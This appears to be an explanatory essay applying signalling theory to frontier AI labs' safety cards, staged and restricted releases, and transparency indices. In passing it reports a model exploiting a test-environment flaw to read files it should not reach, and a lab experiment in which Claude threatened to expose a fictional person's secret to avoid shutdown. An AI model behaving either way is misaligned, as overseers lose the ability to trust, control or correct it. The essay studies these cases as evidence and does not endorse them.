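# Are AI labs' safety cards and staged releases credible signals of concern about risk?

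## What safety cards and staged releases are

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models and are known as frontier labs. When one of them releases a model, it usually publishes a safety card, a long document that describes what the model can do, which tests staff ran and which dangers they found. Sometimes it also limits access, either through a staged release, in which only chosen partners get the model at first, or by selling the public a version that refuses certain work. A company worried about its product might well take both steps. But both also advertise that the company has built something unusually powerful, which is a valuable claim for a business that sells models and raises money on their promise. Observers therefore disagree about whether the documents and restrictions reveal concern.

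### From the model card to the system card

Safety cards descend from a proposal about fairness. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked developers to attach a record of one or two pages to each model they released. Commercial face recognition had failed on the faces of darker-skinned women, and outsiders had learned of such failures only when people ran into them. The proposed card has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The paper includes example cards for a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments. None of the headings covers whether to release the model. Mitchell and colleagues also gave developers a commercial reason to take part, since buyers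 could compare cards to find the model that suited them.

A system card covers the product around a model as well as the model itself. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, and compares the model to an engine that needs the rest of the car, which here means the interface, filters and monitoring. Meta has published 22 system cards on matters such as how Facebook and Instagram rank posts, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the term for reports on their frontier models. Microsoft writes "transparency notes", and Google has kept "model card". For frontier models, a system card (or safety card) is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, test results, risks and safeguards.

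No common standard sets what a safety card must contain. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, reported that the system card for v3.2, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, did not mention pre-release safety tests. Outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had skipped the tests or run them without disclosing it.

At the other extreme stands Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on September 1 and runs past 200 pages. Its main parts are these:

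| Part | First page | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 14 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, catastrophic harm from a misbehaving model |
| Cyber | 45 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws; strength of the blocks on misuse |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 59 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
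| Agentic safety | 77 | Misuse of the model when it operates computers; resistance to instructions planted by outsiders |
| Alignment assessment | 90 | Deception, evasion of oversight, cheating during training |
| Model welfare | 139 | The model's apparent preferences and view of its own circumstances |
| Capabilities | 166 | Scores in coding, science, office work, languages and health |

The capabilities part takes up some 40 pages, more than the part on catastrophic risk. In the executive summary, Anthropic claims record scores on several outside benchmarks and, for some coding work, the same performance as the previous model at about half the cost. Two paragraphs earlier, the company reports that an outside tester caught the model using a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. The document contains both sales material and admissions, so a reader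 cannot treat all of it as one or the other.

Cards also change after publication. Anthropic (2026) recorded in the changelog of its card for the preceding pair of models that it had corrected the summary's rating of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the body. For the September models, the company raised its estimate to "low".

### Ways of limiting a release

In a staged release, a developer makes a model available in steps. The developer can release successively larger versions, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, or start with a few testers and extend access to everyone. It can also open the model to everyone at once and loosen the safeguards over time. In a restricted release, only selected organisations or testers get the model, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

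A model's small size is no longer much of a sign of caution, because companies now sell small models as cheaper options. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series came in three versions. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* describes Sol as the strongest, Terra as the one for everyday work and Luna as the cheapest. OpenAI first released all three to the same small group of partners.

When a lab limits a model to certain users, it can be hard to tell at first whether the limit is part of a staged release. Google said in September 2026 that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If general access follows, that restriction will have been the first step of a staged release. The interval can be very short. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes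 AI Costs* reports that OpenAI reserved its most capable cybersecurity model for vetted teams in November 2026, saying that general release was too risky, and put models with comparable capabilities on open sale two weeks later. Better safeguards or competition could explain the change, and the dates alone do not show which.

Limits imposed through safeguards are the least visible, because everyone appears to have the model. According to Anthropic's launch announcement of June 9, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was open to all, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place on certain topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November Fable 5.2 still blocked the writing of software exploits and most biology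 research tasks, but that in early testing Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic maintains that the protection is as robust as before, which would mean the filters became more accurate and no looser, but users who meet fewer refusals cannot tell whether that is so.

Fable also illustrates a fourth arrangement, in which a company sells a general version beside a restricted one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for it. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Help Net Security notes that large business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans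 code for flaws. A company that uses this arrangement gives up the sales that its blocks prevent, but far less than a company that keeps the model off the market.

### How a safety framework links tests to decisions

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The developer names in advance the kinds of harm it fears most and sets a capability threshold for each. It tests every new model, judges which thresholds the model has reached, and puts the matching safeguards in place. According to the summary in Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026), a model's tier under OpenAI's framework determines which controls the company needs before it develops the model further or deploys it. A model in a high tier can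 therefore still be released. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity and released it, offering its most advanced cyber features to vetted users first.

The Fable 5.1 card shows this chain for biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic has two thresholds. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so it kept the previous version's biological safeguards. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it would "treat" that model as having CB-1 capabilities. With this wording, a developer can apply the safeguards as a precaution, without having proved that they are necessary.

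Anthropic is involved in every step of this process. It wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests in-house and weighed the results. It can also change the thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026), a companion document from August, has sections on new ones for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A revision may correct a poorly set threshold or let the company avoid an inconvenient one. Outsiders do some of the checking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a testing organisation. Laws now also require laboratories to publish some of this information. Even so, when a laboratory announces that its model has crossed a threshold, outsiders mainly learn what the laboratory has concluded.

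### Who is listening

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need to know whether promised safeguards exist. They mostly cannot find out, because the details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. Rival labs and a company's own staff receive the same announcements as these groups, but each audience
 starts with different knowledge and has different decisions to make.

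When a company gives a new model only to approved security teams because it is too good at breaking into computers, the public hears a warning, while a bank's head of security hears that a very good tool exists and that other banks may already have it. Praise from early users reinforces the head of security's reading. Help Net Security quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, who called Mythos 5.2 "astonishingly good" at finding bugs.

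Investors may conclude that the company leads its field, or that access to its best product is restricted. They have had reason to pay close attention, because both OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidential papers for stock market listings at valuations near $1 trillion when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*. By November OpenAI had postponed its listing to the following year and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) places the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's market debut.

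A regulator can take the restriction as proof that companies police themselves, or as an admission that the product needs policing. Regulators and courts are also the most likely readers of a system card's duller pages. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents as they come out, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that much of the content has to be there in case something goes wrong. Rival companies read the card for the scores, and perhaps for a hint that the company would slow down if its rivals did.

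Staff are the hardest audience to impress because they can compare a safety card with what they see at work. *Frontier AI employees alarmed* (Morales, 2026) relays a report that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought certain unreleased models were too powerful to release and feared that executives would put profit first. The account is second-hand and does not establish how many employees share the fear, but it suggests why a lab might want its staff, as well as outsiders, to see its caution.

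### Danger, belief and motive

People who argue about whether a restricted release is "real" often conflate three claims: that the model could do serious harm, that the people who run the laboratory think it could, and that this belief led them to restrict it.

Suppose a lab gives its new model to twenty banks and tells everyone else that it is too dangerous to sell. The model may be dangerous, the executives may believe that it is, and that belief may be why they limit its release, but these three things do not always occur together. In one case, the model could break into hospitals, but the engineers tested it badly and nobody at the company suspects the danger. The executives limit sales because they have too few chips to serve more customers. In a second case, the engineers tested the model only against old, unprotected software, which it broke easily. The executives hold it back because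 they believe it is dangerous, although it is harmless. In a third case, the model is dangerous and the executives know it, but they planned to sell it to everyone until a government asked them to wait. Belief in the danger can exist without being the motive, as in this third case, but it cannot be the motive if the executives do not hold it.

A lab may restrict a release because a government asked it to. Engadget and The New Indian Express report that OpenAI limited the GPT-5.6 preview to trusted partners at the US administration's request, and that it said publicly it did not want such a process to become the norm. The restriction was therefore not a sign of OpenAI's own alarm, however dangerous the model was.

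Each claim needs different evidence. Test results, especially from outsiders, help show whether a model is dangerous. What executives say and do in private helps show whether the company believes it is. Judging motive requires asking what the company would have done if it had thought the model harmless, and the answer can mislead when a company has several reasons for the same act. A lab that fears its model and is also short of chips would have limited sales even without the fear, but that doesn't make the fear less real.

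Such mixtures of motive are probably common, so "concern or marketing" is a poor way to put the question. In the June announcement, Anthropic said it had set Fable 5's filters conservatively in order to release the model "both safely and quickly", so the decision reflected both caution about misuse and a wish to start selling soon. OpenAI's preparations for GPT-5.6 were similar. The company spent 700,000 hours of chip time looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The scale of that search suggests concern about misuse, but Engadget traces it to what had just happened to Anthropic, which had shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a government directive, reportedly because other companies had warned the authorities about jailbreaks. OpenAI had reason to do the same work whether it feared harm or feared losing the right to sell its model.

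## What signalling theory says about warnings that also advertise

A company can have good reason to do the same thing whether it fears harm or only lost sales, a problem that OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 illustrates. Economists have worked on this problem since 1973, when Michael Spence asked why employers pay more for applicants with degrees. He showed that employers can have reason to do so even if students learn nothing useful at university, as long as able students find the degree easier to earn. Less able applicants then decide that the degree isn't worth the effort, so employers can use it to tell the two groups apart.

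A restricted release can work in the same way. Outsiders cannot directly observe a laboratory's concern about its model, but they can see that it has turned customers away and ask whether an unconcerned laboratory would have done the same. If the answer is no, the restriction is a costly signal, which is credible because a sender without the claimed quality or intent would lose too much by sending it.

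### Who would find the act too expensive

Spence's condition compares one benefit with two costs. Outsiders can tell concerned and unconcerned laboratories apart by an act if

cost to a concerned laboratory < benefit of being believed < cost to an unconcerned laboratory.

Suppose a laboratory gains 10 from convincing outsiders that it is concerned about risk, through lighter regulation, easier hiring and customers' trust, but loses 14 in sales if it holds a model back. A laboratory that thinks the model is harmless would end up 4 worse off by holding it back, so it keeps selling. A laboratory that fears the model also expects to avoid 8 in lawsuits, scandal and harm it would regret, so it ends up 4 better off by holding the model back. Only the concerned laboratory restricts the model, so outsiders who see the restriction can infer the concern. Economists call this a separating outcome.

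Now suppose restricting a model also brings a publicity payoff of 5, because investors and customers think highly of a model said to be too dangerous to sell. A laboratory gets this payoff whatever its motives, since the payoff depends on what people think of the model. Each laboratory now stands to gain 15. The concerned one has a net gain of 9 and the unconcerned one a net gain of 1, so both restrict their models. In this pooling outcome, outsiders learn nothing about concern from the restriction, even if everything both laboratories have published about their models is true.

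That result assumes that outsiders keep taking restriction as a sign of concern. If they notice that unconcerned laboratories restrict models too, they will trust the act less, and the payoff of 10 from trust will shrink. Suppose that it shrinks in proportion to their confidence that a restricting laboratory is concerned, and that half of all laboratories are concerned. If every laboratory restricted its models, outsiders would be 50% confident, and an unconcerned laboratory would gain 5 in trust and 5 in publicity but lose 14 in sales, so it would stop. Imitation settles at about one unconcerned laboratory in nine. Outsiders are then 90% confident, and the gains of 9 in trust and 5 in publicity equal the lost sales. If publicity is worth 9 or more, all unconcerned laboratories imitate, because the 5 in trust that comes with 50% confidence is enough to cover the rest of the lost sales. A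 warning can therefore have some advertising value and still be informative, provided that value is not too large.

A concerned laboratory can also respond by holding the model back 50% longer. This raises the cost to 9 for a concerned laboratory and 21 for an unconcerned one, so with a combined benefit of 15, only the concerned laboratory gains from the restriction. The more attention a warning earns, therefore, the longer or stricter the restriction behind it must be before outsiders have reason to believe it. Restrictions are also weak evidence of concern when a company gives up little by imposing them. A company with too few chips to serve the public, for example, loses almost nothing by limiting access, so outsiders should infer little from that decision even if the model gets no publicity.

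### How far one act should move an observer

In practice, some concerned laboratories sell anyway because they need the money, and some unconcerned ones hold back for other reasons. An observer can account for this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The observer starts with the odds that a laboratory is concerned, then multiplies them by how often concerned laboratories take the action divided by how often unconcerned ones do.

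An observer might start out thinking that a laboratory is equally likely to be concerned about risk or not. If 80% of concerned laboratories and 40% of unconcerned ones would restrict a certain model, concerned laboratories are twice as likely to restrict it, so seeing this laboratory do so should raise the observer's belief that it is concerned from 50% to 67%. If only 5% of unconcerned laboratories would restrict the model, concerned ones are 16 times as likely to, and the belief should rise to 94%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how likely an unconcerned laboratory would be to take the same step, which is why arguments about a particular release often focus on how much money the company gave up and what other reasons it had.

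People who agree about those frequencies can still disagree about the laboratory because they start from different beliefs. A sceptic who starts at 10% should move only to 18% on the weaker evidence, and to 64% on the stronger. The sceptic and a less sceptical reader will each find the other's reading of the same announcement odd, though neither has made a mistake.

Failing to act is also evidence. In the first case, 20% of concerned laboratories and 60% of unconcerned ones would sell freely, so an observer who starts at even odds and sees a free sale should lower the probability that the laboratory is concerned to 25%. Several independent acts can together be strong evidence. For example, two acts that each double the odds raise the probability from 50% to 80%. But a safety card and a restricted release that one team planned for one launch are closer to a single act, and an observer who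 counts them twice will be overconfident. An observer who is 94% confident that a laboratory is concerned also shouldn't assume a 94% chance that its model is dangerous.

### Words and silence

Much of what laboratories publish is close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that costs the sender nothing, whether or not it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a listener can still learn something from an expert's cheap talk if the two want similar things, and that the expert's messages become vaguer as their interests diverge. An engineer who tells a colleague that a model frightens her is usually worth believing because she gains nothing by misleading him, but a company that tells investors the same thing may gain whether or not it is true.

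In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) applies this thinking to developers. She uses "beneficence signalling" for all the ways developers can convey that their technology and methods are good for society, including press releases, ethical principles and conduct that nobody intended as a message. She argues that a statement of good intent signals that intent only if developers who make such statements are the ones who behave well, reliably enough for an audience to learn the connection. She therefore asks how hard each signal is to fake, meaning to send without doing what it stands for. But a company that sends very expensive signals may fall behind its competitors.

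Rosenstock also warns against treating every misleading signal as a lie. Companies send some signals unintentionally, and audiences attach meanings that the company never had in mind. A lab might restrict a model purely out of caution, and the press might then turn the restriction into an advertisement. The lab benefits from publicity it did not seek, but the restriction still becomes weaker evidence of concern.

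When a company can prove what it knows, its silence can be more informative than what it says. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently explained why in 1981. Suppose five laboratories have each scored a model for danger, from 1 for the safest to 5 for the most dangerous. Each score occurs once, everyone knows that the tests took place, and any laboratory can prove its result. If all five stay silent, outsiders will assume that each model scored the average, 3. The laboratories with a 1 and a 2 look worse than they are, so they publish. Outsiders then assume a 4 for the remaining three, so the laboratory with a 3 publishes. That raises the assumed score to 4.5, and the laboratory with a 4 publishes too. Only the laboratory with a 5 stays silent, so everyone can infer its score.

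This unravelling requires conditions that often do not hold for AI laboratories. Outsiders may not know whether a test took place, as with DeepSeek's v3.2. If half of all laboratories never ran the test, those with a 4 or a 5 can hide among them, because the average danger among laboratories that publish no score is then only about 3.4. Some companies cannot prove their results, and a score from a test that a company designed and ran itself is close to cheap talk. Readers may also fail to notice that a 200-page document omits a result, in which case the omission does not hurt the company.

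Disclosure can also do harm. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* notes that the information needed to show that a system poses no threat may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. A laboratory that explains exactly how its model broke into a network also tells criminals how to do it. A careful company may therefore withhold the same details as an evasive one. Brundage's suggestions include neutral auditors who confirm a claim without publishing the evidence, and laws that make every company share the same information, so that none is at a disadvantage for disclosing first.

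The hardest condition to meet for frontier AI is that outsiders must agree on which results are bad news. A high score for hacking, for example, is good news to a bank's head of security. A laboratory may therefore be eager to publish results that sound like admissions of danger. Weak safeguards or poor protection against theft attract no buyers, so volunteering those findings is better evidence of candour than reporting how dangerous a model could be in the wrong hands.

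### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. It takes four mechanisms of costly signalling from the study of international relations and gives examples of each from AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the same four to examine how the United States could assure rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. It sorts the mechanisms by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes that cost.

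| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | CSET's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public policy statements, commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Licensing and registration, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
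| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Bomb shelters are an example of a reducible cost. A government that builds them pays immediately, but loses fewer people if it goes to war. The shelters suggest that the government is prepared to fight, because one that never meant to fight would get nothing for the money. Public promises tie a leader's hands, because a leader who breaks one loses face at home or abroad.

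A safety card is mainly a sunk cost, because the laboratory pays its testers and writers before publication and cannot get the money back. This cost is small beside the revenue of a frontier model, even for a long card such as Anthropic's for Claude Mythos Preview, which the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* puts at 244 pages. An unconcerned company can therefore pay it as easily as a concerned one, and where the law requires a card, both must publish one. The promises inside a card are a stronger signal, because they tie the company's hands to the extent that outsiders can catch it breaking them.

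A restricted release costs sales for as long as it lasts. CSET's report treats a comparable delay as an installment cost, but the label fits only loosely, because an installment cost falls due whatever the sender later does, and a laboratory can usually lift a restriction when it likes. Outsiders can see what the company has given up so far but can only guess what it will give up later. The company can also earn back some of the money if its chosen partners pay well or the publicity brings in customers after general release. The cost is reducible to that extent, but in a way that makes the signal less convincing. The bomb shelters pay off only for a government that fights, while a company can recoup lost sales even if it was never worried.

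A lab that pauses training leaves chips idle and gives rivals time to catch up. It cannot sell a pause to a select group of customers, so it has fewer ways to recover the loss, although it may still win attention. If it also announces what must happen before work resumes, it makes it harder for itself to resume early.

Audits come closest to meeting Spence's condition, because they are riskier for a laboratory with more to hide. Every laboratory pays the fee and gives up some staff time, but the risk of a bad report matters more, and a careless laboratory has more reason to expect one. This holds only if the laboratory cannot choose what the auditor sees or suppress the findings. Brundage gives the example of a laboratory that deceptively picks which model to show its auditors.

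CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that carry a penalty for the sender if it backs down. That fits tied hands well but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it keeps its word. A sunk cost can show that a company cared enough to bear it, but it doesn't commit the company to its course afterwards. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments, which makes it hard for an official to judge how costly a gesture was.

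A signal can also lose meaning as companies learn how it benefits them, which Rosenstock calls gamification. Suppose that at first only 5% of unconcerned laboratories would consider a restricted release. If 40% of them come to favour the idea after seeing how much attention the first restrictions attracted, a restricted release that once justified 94% confidence that a laboratory was concerned now justifies only 67%. A laboratory that restricts its model in the later period may be just as worried as the pioneer and give up just as much money, but outsiders have less reason to believe that it is worried.

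### GPT-4's card and Claude's delay

CSET's report applied its categories to two decisions by AI companies. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4. According to the report, this went a step beyond a public statement but had not done much to persuade people of OpenAI's commitment to safety. A few months earlier OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, which appeared to spur "frantic corner-cutting" at other companies. The report also mentioned criticism of OpenAI over copyright, labour conditions and how easily users got past its products' safeguards.

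Anthropic, by contrast, had built its chatbot, Claude, but held it back until another company had released something similarly capable. The report said that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more credible by giving up possible revenue, and classed the loss as an installment cost. It also said that Anthropic wanted to encourage responsible norms in the industry and did not intend to recover the money through a larger market share. In a summary, the technology journalist Orland (2023) wrote that Anthropic had kept its technology off the market to avoid stoking hype.

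The comparison is reasonable on cost. OpenAI paid for a document and sold the model, while Anthropic went without sales. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said on a podcast that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and feared that releasing it would push other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. According to NDTV, Anthropic lost its chance to lead the market because it waited. An unannounced delay also brings no publicity while it lasts, so a company has one less reason to fake concern.

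The judgement about motive is harder to support. Amodei is describing his own company favourably, after the fact, to an audience that includes customers and recruits. A young company with an unfinished product and few chips might have waited just as long without any concern about risk. Ruling that out would require knowing what Anthropic could have sold in 2022 and what its managers said to each other at the time. Even if Amodei's account is accurate, the delay shows worry about a race between companies, which an early chatbot can start without being dangerous itself.

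The report soon became known for a dispute between Helen Toner, one of its three authors and then an OpenAI board member, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Futurism, relaying a New York Times account of an email from Altman, reports that he reprimanded her and said the paper put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, also citing the Times, reports that he tried to have her removed. In November 2023 Toner and other directors dismissed Altman, who returned within days.

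Toner denies that the directors fired Altman over the paper's argument. In a later podcast interview, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, she said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out, and that this further damaged their trust in him. Hers is one side of a bitter dispute, but signalling theory supports Altman's complaint about the weight of her criticism. Directors usually praise their own company, and one who praises a rival risks her seat, so people pay attention when she does. Altman was afraid that regulators would treat Toner's paper, a general study of how organisations send signals, as a signal itself.

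### When rivals suspect exaggeration

Rival laboratories are especially suspicious of warnings, because a company that frightens its competitors into slowing down may take the lead. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, models this suspicion as a game between two laboratories. Each has a private warning system that gives it evidence about an approaching risk, and must decide whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Neither can be sure that the other hasn't inflated its evidence.

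The first result is that fear of losing their place in the race leads laboratories to set their risk threshold for acting too high, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, hysteresis being the tendency of a system to remain in its old state after conditions have changed. The second result is that a laboratory that discloses selectively to make a danger look more severe can undermine trust in the evidence it and its rival share. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

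Warnings are more credible when a rival can check them, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a laboratory would warn its rival 90% of the time if a danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, since the rival's delay is useful either way. A rival that initially gave the danger a 50% chance of being real should be 60% confident after hearing the warning. If it needs to be 80% confident before it stops, it will carry on even when the warning is true. Now suppose the rival's own tests expose 90% of false alarms and never reject a true warning. Only 6% of harmless cases would then produce a warning that passes the tests, so the rival should be 94% confident in one that does, even though the laboratory is no more honest than before.

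A rival's indifference therefore does not prove that a warning was empty. The rival may have believed that the danger was possible and still preferred not to be the one who stopped. Exaggeration can also have motives other than greed. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus about the company's blackmail exercise, an experiment in which Claude threatened to expose a fictional person's secret to avoid being shut down. The researcher said the team wanted findings for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". Someone who sincerely fears AI could well design such a test. But an audience that learns that a laboratory chose an example for its emotional effect has reason to wonder how typical it is, and may be less likely to believe the laboratory's next warning.

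Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises a related model of how trust between companies affects whether they race. In the model, firms with little trust in one another always race until disaster strikes, while firms with intermediate trust may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever, and firms that can detect cheating quickly enough have reason to honour a decision to stop. Clark concludes that companies need ways to share information openly and check it. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, which has publicly called for more caution, so his company has an interest in the argument. The model also assumes that continued racing is certain to end in disaster, and a reader who rejects that assumption need not accept its bleakest result.

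### Promises about a more powerful future

Safety frameworks contain promises about models that do not exist yet. Patell and Guest discuss the equivalent problem for states, asking how a country that may one day have an AI system powerful enough to overwhelm its rivals could persuade them beforehand that it would hold back. Laboratories have far less power and must obey the law, so the conclusions only partly apply to them, but they face two of the same difficulties.

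The first is the power shift problem, in which a penalty that restrains a country now may mean little once it has become much stronger. An aggressive country can promise restraint, wait until it has the advantage and then break its word, because its own voters and foreign governments may be unable or unwilling to punish it. A laboratory could likewise outgrow the few investors whose goodwill it needed when it made a promise. It would still have to answer to customers, staff and courts, so breaking a promise would do more harm to a company than to an unrivalled state.

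Signalling models usually assume that a sender's character is fixed, so what it reveals now will still be true later. The type shift problem arises because senders change. Governments change personnel, and people change their minds when they get close to great power. A laboratory's founders may be sincerely worried about risk when they adopt a safety framework, but their successors may not be. Outsiders who correctly inferred the founders' concern from their conduct would be wrong to assume that the successors share it.

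Sunk costs are poor signals in this setting because the sender with worse intentions can have more reason to pay them, which reverses Spence's condition. In the example at the start, the concerned laboratory could act at lower cost. But an aggressive country gains more than a restrained one from being trusted, since trust gives it time to build up the power it intends to use. Suppose that being left alone by regulators is worth 10 to a careful laboratory and 20 to a reckless one that plans to cut corners. If a display of caution costs either of them 12, only the reckless one will pay. Installment costs have the same weakness, because the sender pays them whatever it does later.

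Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as money that a country deposits with a third party and loses if it breaks its commitment. A laboratory could similarly post a bond that it forfeits if an independent body finds that it released a model without the promised safeguards. The bond would have to exceed the profit from breaking the promise, which could be enormous for a frontier model, and such schemes have little precedent. An even stronger option is to make the forbidden act impossible, for example by building AI systems that lack a dangerous ability or reliably refuse to use it. Developers do not yet know how to guarantee such refusals, and outsiders would have to verify that the company had no secret system that would not refuse.

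Commitments are easier to make when the audience is already uncertain. Patell and Guest point out that a rival country may doubt that overwhelming power is possible, or that the United States would want to use it in this way. Reassurance then only has to shift the rival's beliefs enough to make an attack unattractive, and several imperfect measures together may do that. An insurer or regulator dealing with a lab is often in a similar position. It only has to judge whether it is confident enough in the company's sincerity to issue a policy or to put off writing a rule for another year.

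## What the published documents contain and what outsiders can check

An insurer or regulator judging a laboratory usually starts with the documents it publishes. Researchers have compared these documents in several ways, and most found that developers write more about what their models can do than about how they tested those models for danger.

### Scoring companies on openness

The best-known comparison is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 questions, such as whether a company discloses the hardware it trained its model on, and awards a point for each question the company answers adequately. Two team members separately scored each company on every question and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then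 settled their differences and let the companies respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | What the team scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Information already public |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies wrote for the Index, on the same questions |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies' reports or the team's own research, on mostly new questions |

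The fall from 58 to 41 is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because 55 of the 2025 questions were new, only nine stayed the same, and the team made several others stricter. A change of method also contributed much to the rise in 2024, because companies that wrote their own reports disclosed information they had never published. Participation is easier to compare. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Anthropic submitted one in 2024 but not in 2025.

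A company's total score is weak evidence of whether it worries about risk. The questions cover safety, but also water use, data workers' pay and the company's organisation chart. IBM scored 95 for Granite 3.3, and it built one model in the Granite family for about $10 million. xAI, the developer of Grok, scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five scored companies that belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a very high one. If so, careful and careless laboratories would end up with similar scores.

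Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results of pre-release risk tests when they released the model. Three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests, and no company released them for its safeguard tests.

Scores also depend heavily on the method. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used AI models to search the web for documentation on 50 models and vote on whether developers covered each topic in detail, merely mentioned it or left it out, at a total cost of less than $3. xAI scored about 80%, among the best results. Safety topics made up 45% of the score, and the review included Grok 4.1, whereas Wan and colleagues had scored the older Grok 3. But in an automated count of topics,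 a confident paragraph about a test can score as well as a rigorous test. A developer could raise its score by writing something under every expected heading. That would be safetywashing, which means creating an appearance of safety through disclosures or metrics that do little to improve it.

The inventors of the model card hoped that buyers would compare cards, but there is little sign that people who download free models do so. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. All but two had a card, and about three-quarters had fields specifically about safety, although many developers offered only general warnings that a model might produce harmful content. The number of downloads had almost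 no relation to how often a card used safety-related terms. Paying customers, such as a bank that buys access to Claude, may be more demanding.

### What laboratories leave out of weapons tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a narrower checklist that gives a better view of the tests themselves. It proposes 28 criteria, in six categories, for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Among other things, a developer should state how many questions a test contains, how human experts score on it and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

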